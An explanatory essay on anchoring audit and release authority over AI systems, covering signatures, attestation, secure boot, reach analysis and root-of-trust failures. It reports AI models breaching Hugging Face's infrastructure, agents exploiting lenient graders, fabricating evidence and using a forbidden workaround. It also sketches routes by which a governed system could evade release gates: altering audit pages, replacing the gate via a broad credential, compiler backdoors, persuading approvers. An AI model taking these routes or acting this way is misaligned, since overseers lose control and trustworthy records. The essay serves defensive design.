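# Anchoring Audit and Release Authority over AI Systems: Fixed and Revocable Roots of Trust

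## What audit and release authority are, and what threatens them

Audit authority over an AI system is the power to obtain and check records of what the system is and what it did. Release authority is the power to permit or refuse a model, an update to a model, or a single action such as a payment. A company's own safety staff, an outside evaluator or a government can hold either power. The records and approvals are computer files, so anyone with access to the right machine can edit them. Cryptography makes such edits detectable if the checker starts from something the AI system cannot change, such as a key fixed in hardware or held by an outside body. Engineers call that starting point a root of trust, or an anchor. The governed system is the AI system under control, together with every tool, account and pipeline it can use.

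An approval depends on the records behind it. Someone who approves a model based on test results has approved the wrong thing if the results belong to an earlier version or if somebody has edited them. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, argues that governance without audit logs and attestation has no verifiable records to work from. A case from November 2026 illustrates how much the choice of records can matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen both the public and the private version of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, along with other internal data. It concluded, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that the public version understated how far the company's AI development was speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk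 Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public version would have had a hard time finding that out.

Records alone do not stop anything. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under evaluation had got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The company had seen warning signs in late May and let the evaluation run, according to its own technical report, which Constantin covered in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A gate checks an approval against the anchor and blocks whatever lacks one. If the evaluation had needed to pass a gate after the warning signs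 appeared, someone would have had to sign for it to continue, though this helps only if that person is prepared to refuse.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Secretary of Homeland Security release authority over privately built models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the Secretary's order.

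### Hashes, signatures and anchors

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns any file, from a one-line note to a model of several hundred gigabytes, into 256 bits. If one bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the hash change. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash; blind search would take roughly 2^256 attempts. Two people can therefore compare hashes to check that they are discussing the same model.

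A hash does not show who made a file, and a forger can compute a new hash for a forged file. A digital signature links the file to a signer's key. The signer holds a private key that no one else has, and anyone may have the matching public key. The signer applies the private key to the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the result came from that private key and that file. A valid signature does not show whose key it was or whether a thief was using it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit records for AI decisions, concludes from Sigstore, a signing service for software, that signatures become useful in practice only with known identities, trust roots and public records behind them.

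A chain of trust supplies the identities. If a verifier knows Alice's public key, and Alice has signed a statement that a certain key belongs to Bob, then the verifier can accept Bob's signature too, and so on. Computers start up the same way. A small program in read-only memory checks the next program before running it, and that program checks the operating system. Each chain has to begin with something the verifier accepts without proof, called the anchor. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez et al., 2026) lists the usual kinds, including unchangeable start-up memory and hardware security modules.

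A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores private keys and signs with them internally. Software sends it a hash and gets back a signature, and the key never leaves the device. An intruder who takes over the attached computer cannot copy the key but can request signatures for as long as the break-in lasts.

An attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which software it is running. Many server processors can produce one for a trusted execution environment, a region of the machine that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. The processor computes a measurement, usually a chain of hashes over the code and data it loads, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes what a verifier checks. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's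 certificates, because otherwise anyone could have written the attestation. The measurement must match a reference that the verifier trusts, because a genuine processor will also sign measurements of the wrong software. The attestation must also contain a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just sent, because otherwise an attacker could tamper with the software and replay an earlier attestation.

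*MemTrust* (2026), a design for storing the memory of AI systems, includes access rules in the measurement. If a cloud administrator quietly edits the rules, the measurement changes and clients can no longer connect. Infosecurity Magazine reported that an industry specification named TRACE now extends attestation to records of what AI agents do.

Attestation has limits that affect everything built on it. Joia Neto and colleagues point out that attestation on today's phones lets a remote server verify that the right program started, but provides little evidence about what happens to the program afterwards. The verifier must also trust the company that made the chip. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Trust then depends on the vendor's endorsements and on the independence of whoever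 checks the reports.

### An example laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory trains large models. Its AI agents write much of the code and run the deployment pipeline, the programs that move a trained model to the servers where customers use it. An outside auditor tests each model. Five people each hold a release key in a separate hardware security module, and an approval is valid only if at least three of them sign it (a threshold signature). A gate on the servers loads a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) only if they have been approved.

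The pipeline produces a weights file. The auditor computes its hash, tests the model, and signs a report that includes the hash. The key holders read the report, and three of them sign an approval for the same hash. Before loading the file, the gate recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the approval, and checks the signatures. If a single weight has changed since the audit, the hashes differ and the model does not load. The gate checks the signatures against a list of public keys, five for the key holders and one for the auditor. The list is itself signed with a root key, whose public half the laboratory stored in the gate's hardware at the outset. This root public key is the gate's anchor. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes a similar gate for small devices, which ties a model's hash to a security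 chip so that the model runs only when both hardware and model are in the expected state.

The auditor can request an attestation that the servers are running this gate. That check has a different anchor, the chip manufacturer's key.

The laboratory is invented, but companies now report a similar division of labour. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. On Anthropic's scale, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any moment. According to a stock market filing covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September,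 and the company increasingly uses it to review code and to automate evaluations and safety audits. Its role in evaluations and audits matters more for audit authority than its share of the code, because the governed system is helping to produce the evidence about itself.

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which released them while preparing to sell shares to the public, but METR's outside assessment reached a similar conclusion. KSL reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's own help was the likely reason for much of the change. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training fully on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes coding agents that speed up research but perform unevenly.

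None of this measures permissions, since an agent can write nine-tenths of a company's code and hold no release key. But the build scripts, the page on which key holders read the audit report and the gate itself are also code that agents could write, and people can read only a little of what agents do. At Anthropic, Raj reports, a monitor checks every agent action on the internal platform before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. The monitoring system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human. Anthropic also looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on its chat service and found that a code reviewer built on Claude could have stopped roughly one in three of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That result supports using such a reviewer, but not letting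 it approve releases alone, because it would have missed about two in three of those bugs.

### Who might attack, and how

The least familiar adversary is the governed system itself. It can pose a threat without stealing a key, because its reach includes everything it can change, sign or cause to be approved, directly or through others. For example, an agent that maintains the key holders' web page could alter the test results there, and three honest key holders would then sign. The agent could do this without malice if the need for approval stood in the way of a goal it was pursuing.

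An outside intruder has to break in first. The intruder may want to copy release keys or make the servers run a doctored model, and may find it easiest to take over one of the laboratory's agents and use the access it already has.

Insiders begin with legitimate access. An insider may be a single employee, like the malicious administrator in *MemTrust* who deletes the latest log entries to hide an intrusion, or the operator, meaning the laboratory's own management. An operator can limit an audit without forging anything. When METR assessed Anthropic between August and October 2026, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions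 and disclose that redactions existed, and Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Outsiders still cannot check the reasoning in full, as one of Anthropic's co-founders acknowledged. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would widen the audit considerably, but it would still depend on the company's consent.

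Any of these adversaries can try tampering, which means forging records or approvals while the authority stays in place. In the example laboratory, tampering covers editing the auditor's report, signing with stolen keys, or swapping the weights after the audit. The auditor and the key holders keep their powers, so they may still discover the forgery and block the next release.

The other attack is revocation, which removes the authority. The attacker removes the auditor from the list of recognised keys, installs a gate that doesn't require signatures, or replaces the root public key with one of the attacker's own. A manager can partly achieve this by cancelling the auditor's contract. After revocation, the auditor may still test models and the key holders may still refuse to sign, but their refusal no longer blocks anything. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report events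 of both kinds: a model hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring, and the sabotage of a shutdown instruction.

Revocation is also routine maintenance. When an employee leaves or a thief copies a key, the people in charge must withdraw trust from that key so that its signatures stop counting. The holder of the root key can do this for the five release keys by signing a new list, but there is no higher key that can revoke the root key. If the laboratory has burned the public half of the root key permanently into the gate's hardware, no agent, intruder or manager can remove it. But a thief who obtains the private half can sign a list that names five accomplices, and every gate will accept it for as long as the hardware is in service. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on finding bugs in roots of trust, notes that any flaw in start-up memory or circuit design also becomes permanent at fabrication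 and persists in every deployed device.

The laboratory could instead use an anchor that it can replace after a theft. But anyone who can carry out or imitate the replacement procedure can then install an anchor of their own. In this laboratory, the agents would probably produce the software for that procedure.

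## When an anchor is out of the governed system's reach

Reach includes indirect routes, so working it out takes several rounds. An agent without write access to the gate may be able to edit a script that has it, or draft an update that a busy engineer approves.

Start with an inventory of everything that bears on a release, including files, programs, machines, credentials, keys and the people who approve things. Let R₀ be the items that the governed system can write, sign with or get approved at the outset. Then list the rules that connect the items. For example, whoever controls a build script can change the program it builds, and whoever can get three of the five key holders to sign can obtain an approval. If F(R) is everything that these rules allow a party in control of R to change, each round computes

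Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ F(Rₙ)

The set never shrinks and the inventory is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing. The set at that point is the system's reach. An anchor is out of reach if the set does not contain the anchor, the code that checks approvals against it, or any part of the path to that code. The path includes the source files, the build, the installation and the settings under which the code runs. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a specification for software that runs AI agents, forbids any build flag, environment variable, programming interface or operator override that could disable the approval gate, the audit log or the lock on the trust roots. An agent that could set one such variable would not need to alter the key or the gate.

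Researchers have long studied the same kind of question for access rights. The Take-Grant model, described in *Analysis of access in the Take-Grant model* (2012), represents a computer system as a graph in which one party can take rights from another or pass on its own. Researchers use it to determine whether a given party can get access to a given object in some number of steps.

A system can often get someone else to act for it. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when a less privileged caller tricks it into misusing its authority. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, regards every agent that acts on others' behalf as a potential confused deputy. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines a formal relation for cases where one agent's power to approve gives another agent access to a resource. According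 to an industry analysis cited by Jing (2026) in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a human employee cannot approve their own request, but agents can do so by routing requests through each other. A calculation of reach should therefore treat all of a laboratory's agents as one party.

Nobody can compute reach exactly for a system that runs arbitrary code. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, explain why for a closely related set, the effects an agent can produce by chaining permitted actions. Computing that set exactly would require solving the halting problem, which means predicting whether any given program will ever finish. They recommend using a set that is certain to include all of those effects, even if it also includes some the agent cannot produce. Engineers who cannot tell whether an agent can change something should therefore assume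 that it can. They will reject some safe designs, but if the inventory is complete, they will not certify an anchor that is within reach.

### One credential in the example laboratory

In the example laboratory, agents maintain the training code and the pipeline scripts. Suppose first that all the pipeline can do on the servers is copy weights files into one folder, and that the key holders read the auditor's report on machines the agents do not maintain. The starting set contains the training code and the scripts, the first round adds the weights files in the folder, and the next round adds nothing. The agents can put any file in the folder, but they cannot obtain an approval for it, so the gate will not load it.

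If an engineer who is tired of installing server updates by hand gives the pipeline a deployment credential with administrator rights, the anchor may no longer be out of the governed system's reach.

| Round | What enters the set | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Training code, pipeline scripts | The agents maintain them |
| 1 | Weights files, use of the credential | The scripts produce the files and run with the credential |
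| 2 | The gate program, its settings and its logs | The credential can replace any program on the servers |
| 3 | The choice of which models load | The gate program makes that choice |
| 4 | Nothing | |

No agent has seen the credential or stolen a release key, and the root public key is unaltered in the hardware, but a replacement gate program can run without reading that key. The anchor is therefore within the system's reach unless the hardware also checks the gate program before running it. The auditor's next attestation request would reveal the change, but the unapproved model might have been running for some time by then.

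The laboratory can fix this by splitting the credential in two. The pipeline keeps one that can write only to the weights folder, and people outside the pipeline hold another that can update the gate. The engineers then have to repeat the calculation for the service that issues credentials, since an agent that administers it could grant itself the second credential.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) measured how much narrower credentials reduce what a compromised agent can do. The researchers simulated an environment with 8,100 possible actions and compromised one sub-agent in each of 2,000 random scenarios. When agents passed along a single broad credential, the compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions every time. When each credential covered only the delegated task and worked only for the agent that received it, the sub-agent could perform an average of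 1.5 actions. The 8,100 figure follows almost directly from the set-up, and the researchers work for a company that sells this kind of control. The useful result is that, under narrow credentials, the number of actions available to the sub-agent depended on the size of the task and did not grow with the environment.

However, an inventory can miss some of the ways a system could reach a file. Jing built a gate that compares an agent's commands with a list of protected locations, but attackers could refer to those locations in ways the gate did not recognise, such as by an old-style short file name. In the benchmark, attacks succeeded in 30.8% of cases with the gate alone and in 7.7% when an operating-system sandbox also confined the agent. During one test with the sandbox off, two commands reached the live system through an administrative network share and deleted a protected file. A calculation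 of reach that omitted the share would have wrongly classified that file as safe.

### Six places to put an anchor

The table applies the definition to six places where a laboratory could keep an anchor or the private key behind it. It assumes that the agents hold no broad credential like the one above.

| Placement | Who can alter it | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the model's prompt | Anyone who can edit the prompt; the model can also disregard it | The model's training |
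| Check in the agent's own process | Any code that runs in that process | That the agent never gets its own code to run there |
| Key compiled into a separate process | Whoever builds or installs the program or administers the machine | The operating system and the deployment pipeline |
| Hardware enclave | Whoever supplies the enclave's code and decides which versions verifiers accept | The chip manufacturer and the authors of that code |
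| Offline security module | People with physical access and the module's passcodes | Those people, and the screen that shows them what they are signing |
| Another organisation | Its staff and suppliers | Its independence, the evidence it receives, and the gate that enforces its decisions |

The evidence on prompts conflicts. Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and had each judge 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. That count overstates how often at least one model gave permission, because Jing treated an unanswered request for confirmation as permission. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) found that three other models refused every harmful request in the tests, whether or not the prompt included safety instructions. A smaller model complied. An operator could not have relied on the instruction itself in either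 experiment. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent found a way around the rules of its task, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved it for later use.

A check inside the agent's process protects only against outsiders. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a tool that screens genetic designs made by AI agents and signs the results with a key that, by default, sits in the same process as the screen. According to the paper, such a signature shows only that nobody without access to the process altered the result. The tool records the use of this default key inside the signed result, so a verifier can reject results signed with it.

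An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is much harder to break into. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, rates file permissions as moderate protection against theft of an agent's key, the operating system's keychain as good, and an enclave as strong. In InterSAGE and in the similar design of *AgentKernel* (2026), a separate program keeps the key and signs for the agent, which can only request signatures. *AgentKernel* adds that an enclave makes the key harder to extract even if an attacker controls the machine's operating system. But an agent that can get any signature it requests does not need to extract the key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) partly addresses this problem by binding each signature to the service at the other end of the live network connection, so the model cannot choose which service will accept it.

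Security modules have a similar weakness if two routes lead to the same key. In the design of *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), an agent's requests pass several checks before reaching the module. Developers can also set up Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to obtain signatures from the module directly. If both routes used one key, an agent able to run shell commands could commit code and get a signature without passing any of the checks. The paper's remedy is a separate key for each route. Taking the module offline closes the network routes, and a person then has to carry each request to it.

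Another organisation's key is beyond the laboratory's own credentials, but the governed system may still be able to change things at that organisation if the auditor's engineers use the laboratory's model to write their own software. Keeping the key out of reach also doesn't protect the gate that is meant to check it. In the version of the laboratory with the broad credential, the agents could install a gate that ignores the key even if the auditor kept it in another country.

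### Parallax, Infinity Machine and Nidus

Parallax, the design in Fokou's paper, puts the model and the power to act in separate processes. The agent process runs the conversation with the model. It cannot open files or run commands, and it can connect only to the model's provider and to a second process, the engine. The engine contains a validator called Shield, which checks every action the agent proposes, and the code that carries out permitted actions. At each launch, the agent process tries several things it should be unable to do, such as writing a file to the host machine. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start.

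Fokou describes Shield's configuration as hardcoded in compiled code, with no file for an agent to edit. In the implementation, however, the compiled part is a layer that blocks access to a fixed list of files, including the main settings and the audit log. Shield's ordinary rules are in a text file that this layer protects, and the user can adjust other settings, such as which actions skip one of the classifiers.

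To test the boundary, Fokou bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful actions directly to Shield, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. Shield blocked 277 of them, including all 26 aimed at the validator itself, and let through all 50 legitimate actions. Fokou obtained these figures after closing gaps in the rules that earlier testing had exposed, so they are weaker evidence of how Shield would handle attacks nobody has thought of yet.

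The design has two weaker points under the definition of reach. Shield checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, as Fokou acknowledges. If the engine runs an agent's script with the engine's full access to the machine, the script could rewrite the files that the compiled layer protects. Fokou also assumes that the attacker cannot modify the engine program or the pipeline that delivers it. In the example laboratory, one deployment credential brought both within reach.

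Infinity Machine is a research agent that can rewrite parts of itself, but not the parts that handle grading (Ganesan, 2026). It may propose changes to its prompts, tools, skills and stored advice. A part called the kernel holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the credentials and the gate for self-modifications, none of which is available in the sandboxes where the agents work. The kernel rejects any proposed change that alters even one byte of a kernel file, and it holds suspiciously large improvements for human review.

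Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for one. The agents did exploit lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one iteration. They could do this without modifying a scoring program, by finding solutions that it overrated, so putting a check out of reach does not remove its mistakes.

In a more autonomous mode, an agent writes the scoring program itself. The kernel then tests the program on known cases, another agent attacks it, and a third agent checks the final result without seeing the program. In one of three such runs, the scoring direction was wrong, so worse solutions could rank higher, yet every check passed. The governed system still couldn't reach the kernel, but it had written the standard the kernel enforced.

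Nidus instead keeps its rules in the same file as the software design they govern. In *Nidus*, Gorinevski (2026) calls this recursive self-governance. Whenever an agent proposes a change, even to the rules, an evaluator checks it against the current rules before saving it. In one test, Gorinevski added a rule marked immutable, submitted a requirement that broke it, and then tried to delete the rule. Nidus rejected both the requirement and the deletion.

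The fixed parts are therefore the rules marked immutable and the evaluator that enforces the mark. Rules without the mark have little protection. In a separate test, Gorinevski deleted ten rules from a sandbox copy that lacked the mark, and Nidus allowed all ten deletions. The production version uses the mark.

It is less clear whether the evaluator is out of the agents' reach. Imported rule libraries can add new checking functions to it, and Gorinevski assumes that the people who write those libraries are trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the evaluator. Yet agents from three model families wrote the 100,000-line system under its own rules, and Gorinevski mentions agents editing the verification pipeline. If such an edit can reach the running evaluator without outside approval, the evaluator is within the agents' reach, and a rule is immutable only as long as they don't change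 that code. Nidus can still be useful against careless agents, which is its stated purpose. Gorinevski reports 78 incidents of fabricated evidence and responded by having the server run the tests and compute the hashes itself.

### Objections

When a model writes most of a company's code, someone will eventually ask it to update the gate. Drafting the update does not by itself put the gate within the model's reach, because someone still has to install it. Zhang and Zhang require any change to an approval policy, a sandbox or a log to come through a path outside the agent's authority. The agent's own test results cannot replace that path. In their analysis, a gate tightens security only if passing it requires something the agent cannot produce, such as an outside evaluation or a human countersignature.

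A reviewer might still countersign a flawed draft, and any code that an agent can get approved is within that agent's reach. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, warn that when developers revise an evaluator using outputs that it selected earlier, its blind spots may get worse with each round. Keeping the gate small makes review easier. Jing's gate and its supporting code come to 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, which one person can read. But Jing found four defects by attacking the system and none by reviewing its design. One defect let an agent get a file approved and then replace it before it ran. People outside the governed system should therefore attack each new version of the gate before installing it, using tests that the agents have not seen. Jing did not study supply-chain attacks, so these results do not show whether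 such tests would catch a flaw that an agent had planted.

Persuasion is harder to rule out. After Jing's system denied an agent an operation, the agent once asked, unprompted, for wider access. The request failed because no person was there to approve it. Jing did not measure what happens when a person is there, and notes that "humans are persuadable". Parallax limits the rate of approval requests so that an agent cannot wear people down, and by default it treats five minutes of silence as a refusal. Fokou's scope excludes cases where an agent talks its user into a harmful act.

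Engineers cannot show that a person will refuse an agent's request the way they can show that a process lacks permission to write a file, but they can reduce the agent's access to that person. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends sending requests for greater authority through a separate channel, such as a hardware confirmation device. In the example laboratory, the key holders could refuse to discuss a release with any agent and rely on the auditor's signed report.

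The laboratory can also limit what persuasion achieves. If the release keys can approve a model but not a new gate or a new root key, key holders who are persuaded may let through a bad model, which could be serious, but the gate remains in place for the next model. Zhang and Zhang prove a general result of this kind: an agent's evidence, no matter how misleading, can raise the agent's permissions only to a ceiling that the user fixed in advance, provided that a monitor outside the agent's control correctly checks every protected action. The user can still issue a new grant with a higher ceiling, and an agent could try to persuade the user to do so.

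Separate processes largely turn the problem into one of key management. *BioFirewall* lists what a real deployment would need, including a key outside the screening process, a separate signing service and a procedure for replacing and revoking keys, but implements none of these. Dantuluri and Sundi's system rejected all 200,000 forged credentials they tried, but it accepted a stolen one from an attacker who could also present the victim's identity. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes attackers who take keys from files, logs and memory, or who ask an agent to paste its configuration into the conversation.

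The exchange is still a good one because nobody can list all the circumstances in which a model will ignore its prompt. Engineers can list the keys, the machines that hold them and the programs that can request signatures, and calculate the system's reach from that list, even if they occasionally overlook an entry. Each key on the list gets its authority from another, up to the root key. Because the public half of the root key is fixed in the gate's hardware, the example laboratory has to get the key right before the first server goes into service.

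## Anchors fixed at build time and the ways they fail

An attacker who can replace the gate program can bypass the root public key, so something has to check that program before it runs. The example laboratory's servers do this through a chain of checks at startup.

1. The processor runs boot code from read-only memory. The manufacturer built this code into the chip, and no later software can change it.
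2. The boot code reads a hash from the fuses, tiny links on the chip that someone can burn once and never restore. This is the hash of the public key that verifies the firmware, the low-level software that prepares the machine. The firmware file includes the full key, and the boot code checks it against the hash. A SHA-256 hash takes 256 fuses, while a typical RSA key would take 2,048 or more.
3. The boot code checks the firmware's signature with that key and stops if the check fails. The firmware then checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the gate.
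4. Each stage also hashes the next stage before running it and adds the result to a running measurement.
5. The gate starts and checks approvals against the root public key. In this version of the laboratory, the key is a constant in the gate program.

Engineers call the signature checks secure boot and the hashing measured boot. Secure boot stops a machine from running the wrong software. Measured boot stops nothing, but it gives a remote verifier something to check. If mₙ is the measurement after stage n, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings, then

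mₙ = H(mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(stageₙ))

A change to any stage therefore changes every later measurement. *Mjolnir* describes chips whose signing keys also depend on the measurements, so altered firmware gets a different key and cannot produce the original's signatures.

Anyone who can sign gate programs can sign a new gate containing a different root key, so a compiled-in key is less permanent than one in the fuses. But the fuses may be blank. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that AMD ships its processors that way and that most motherboard makers never burn in a key for checking the main firmware. A laboratory that buys standard servers should find out whether their fuses contain this key.

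If an attestation passes every check, the auditor can conclude that a genuine chip started the expected firmware, operating system and gate, and that this gate contains the expected root key. If the gate works as designed, any model it loads has the required signatures. This chain of checks establishes which files are running, but only the auditor's tests provide evidence about whether the approved model behaves safely. The attestation also doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the gate since it started, or whether the key holders understood what they signed.

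### The argument for a fixed anchor

The argument for fixing the anchor is that nobody can change the boot code or the fuses, so every machine will always start with the same checks. A governed system without the private keys then cannot get an unapproved model past the gate, even if it gains administrator rights on the servers. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The build was honest, so the programs in the chain match the source code that people reviewed.
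2. The code is correct, so each check works on every input an attacker can supply.
3. The private keys stay secret.
4. The signature algorithm holds, so nobody can forge a signature without the private key.

All four premises must hold for as long as the hardware is in service. A key can leak at any time. The other premises are true or false from the start, but a false one may go unnoticed for years. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker had a 1% chance each year of defeating each premise, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in ten years would then be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Real failures are not independent, since a bug in the code can expose a key.

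### Was the build honest?

In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how to hide a backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, without leaving it in any source code. Thompson altered a compiler to recognise the source of the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. A second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source and add both alterations to the new compiler. An attacker who has compiled and installed this version once can restore the original source. Anyone who later uses the installed compiler to rebuild the compiler from the clean source gets another one with the backdoor.

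An agent that maintains the laboratory's compiler could do the same to the gate, making it accept a second root key. Engineers could read every line of source code for the gate and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

David A. Wheeler published a test for this attack in 2005. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compilation is deterministic, the final file should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. To pass the test, an attacker would have to plant a matching backdoor in the second compiler.

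A simpler attack is to tamper with the machine that compiles the program. Reproducible builds address this by having several people compile the same source with the same tools on their own machines. If their hashes match that of the published program, no single machine can have altered it. However, people who share a corrupted compiler will all produce the same corrupted file. Exact matches are also hard to get. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) points out that compilers embed timestamps and parallel builds produce output in varying order, and that one component with such variation anywhere in the chain prevents a match.

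Kettle, their own system, replaces rebuilding with evidence from hardware. It runs each build inside a trusted execution environment and records the source version, dependencies, tools, environment and output hashes in a document. It then places the document's hash in an attestation, so the processor's signature covers everything recorded. A verifier checks one signature and compares a few hashes. A program swapped after the build won't match the hash in the document, and a rewritten document won't match the hash in the attestation.

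The verifier also has to know that the build environment is genuine. Kettle's developers make the environment reproducible, so a verifier can rebuild it from public source and confirm the expected measurement. Exact reproduction is difficult, but only the environment needs it, so ordinary programs can be built in it without being reproducible themselves.

Arko and Asad do not try to prove that the source code is safe, that dependencies have no backdoors, or that the compiler is correct. If the laboratory's agents had planted Thompson's backdoor in the compiler, Kettle would still record that compiler and sign the result. The laboratory would still need Wheeler's test, or a compiler that its agents had never been able to change. A Kettle attestation also depends on the processor maker's keys, so theft of those keys undermines the evidence about both the build and the running gate.

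### Is the code correct?

Even a build that nobody has tampered with reproduces the programmers' mistakes. *Mjolnir* provides the best recent evidence of how common these mistakes are in roots of trust. The researchers examined three open-source projects: Caliptra, which manufacturers build into data-centre chips; OpenTitan, which ships in Chromebooks; and OpenPRoT, which provides firmware for chips that check the rest of a server. They scanned six parts of these projects, totalling about 72,000 lines of firmware and circuit design.

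The system is a sequence of AI agents. One agent studies the project and summarises its security rules. Others each examine one source file and report possible bugs, and a sceptical reviewer rejects most of them. Another agent tries to write a test that triggers each remaining bug in the project's own test environment without altering the project's code. The reviewer also checks each test.

General-purpose bug hunters do badly on this kind of code because many of the flaws never cause a crash. For example, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller had permission to issue them, which could let an unprivileged program read or write memory directly. Some protections also look like mistakes. OpenTitan represents "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4, which differ in eight bits, so that a single flipped bit cannot turn a failed check into a successful one.

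The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs. The number of distinct bugs is probably lower, because the researchers counted 37 of the 64 over repeated scans of the same firmware without removing duplicates. They also counted missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. When more than one maintainer judged the same finding, they agreed about half the time, which was no better than chance, and the researchers settled the disputes by rechecking the source code.

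A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers took Caliptra's core firmware as of March 2026 and listed 34 security bugs that its developers fixed by late October. Five had entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, and seven were refinements such as erasing secrets from memory after use. The firmware has about 37,000 lines, so it contained at least one security bug for every 1,100 lines. Caliptra is an open project with specialist developers and outside scrutiny, so a laboratory's own gate is unlikely to have fewer bugs per line without similar effort.

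With the stronger of two Google models, the system found 17 of the 34 bugs, while the best single agent using the same model found 12. With the weaker model, the system found 10 and the best single agent found 7. The system's first-stage agents had found 18 in that run, but the reviewers wrongly dismissed 8. Repeated scans also gave different results. Over five runs on one part of Caliptra, 16 of 25 distinct issues turned up only once. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct, and developers who rely on such tools should run them several times.

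The timing of these scans matters a great deal. Of the 64 confirmed findings, five were in an OpenTitan chip's circuit design, which becomes permanent at manufacture. The tool is public, and one run cost between about $8 and $180, so attackers can scan the same open designs. A bug found before manufacture can be fixed, which makes the anchor stronger, but once the chips are in service, a bug in their permanent parts is useful mainly to an attacker. The researchers withheld the details of their findings for this reason. Closed designs avoid public scans but can still have serious flaws, as AMD's closed boot code did.

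### Did the keys stay secret?

Intel's Boot Guard follows the chain described above. The computer maker burns the hash of its public key into fuses on the motherboard's main support chip, and the machine then runs only firmware that the maker has signed. In spring 2023 a ransomware group stole files from the computer maker MSI and published them. Binarly, a firmware security company, found Boot Guard private keys for 116 MSI products among the files, and keys for signing firmware updates for 57 products. It reported that some of the Boot Guard keys also affected products from other makers.

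Anyone with those keys could sign malicious firmware that the affected machines would accept as genuine. An attacker still had to get the firmware onto a machine through administrator access, physical access or a fake update. Intel responded that the computer makers generate these keys and that its own signing keys were not involved. MSI had told customers to download firmware only from its official website. That advice helps against fake updates, but not against an intruder who already controls the machine.

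In the PKfail case, the keys had never been secret. On most PCs a Platform Key controls who may change the list of keys that Secure Boot accepts, much as the example laboratory's root key controls its list of release keys. The firmware supplier AMI gave manufacturers sample keys for testing, with labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", and expected them to generate their own before selling anything, but many did not. Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024 after finding that somebody had posted the private half of one test key in a public code repository in late 2022, protected by a four-character password.

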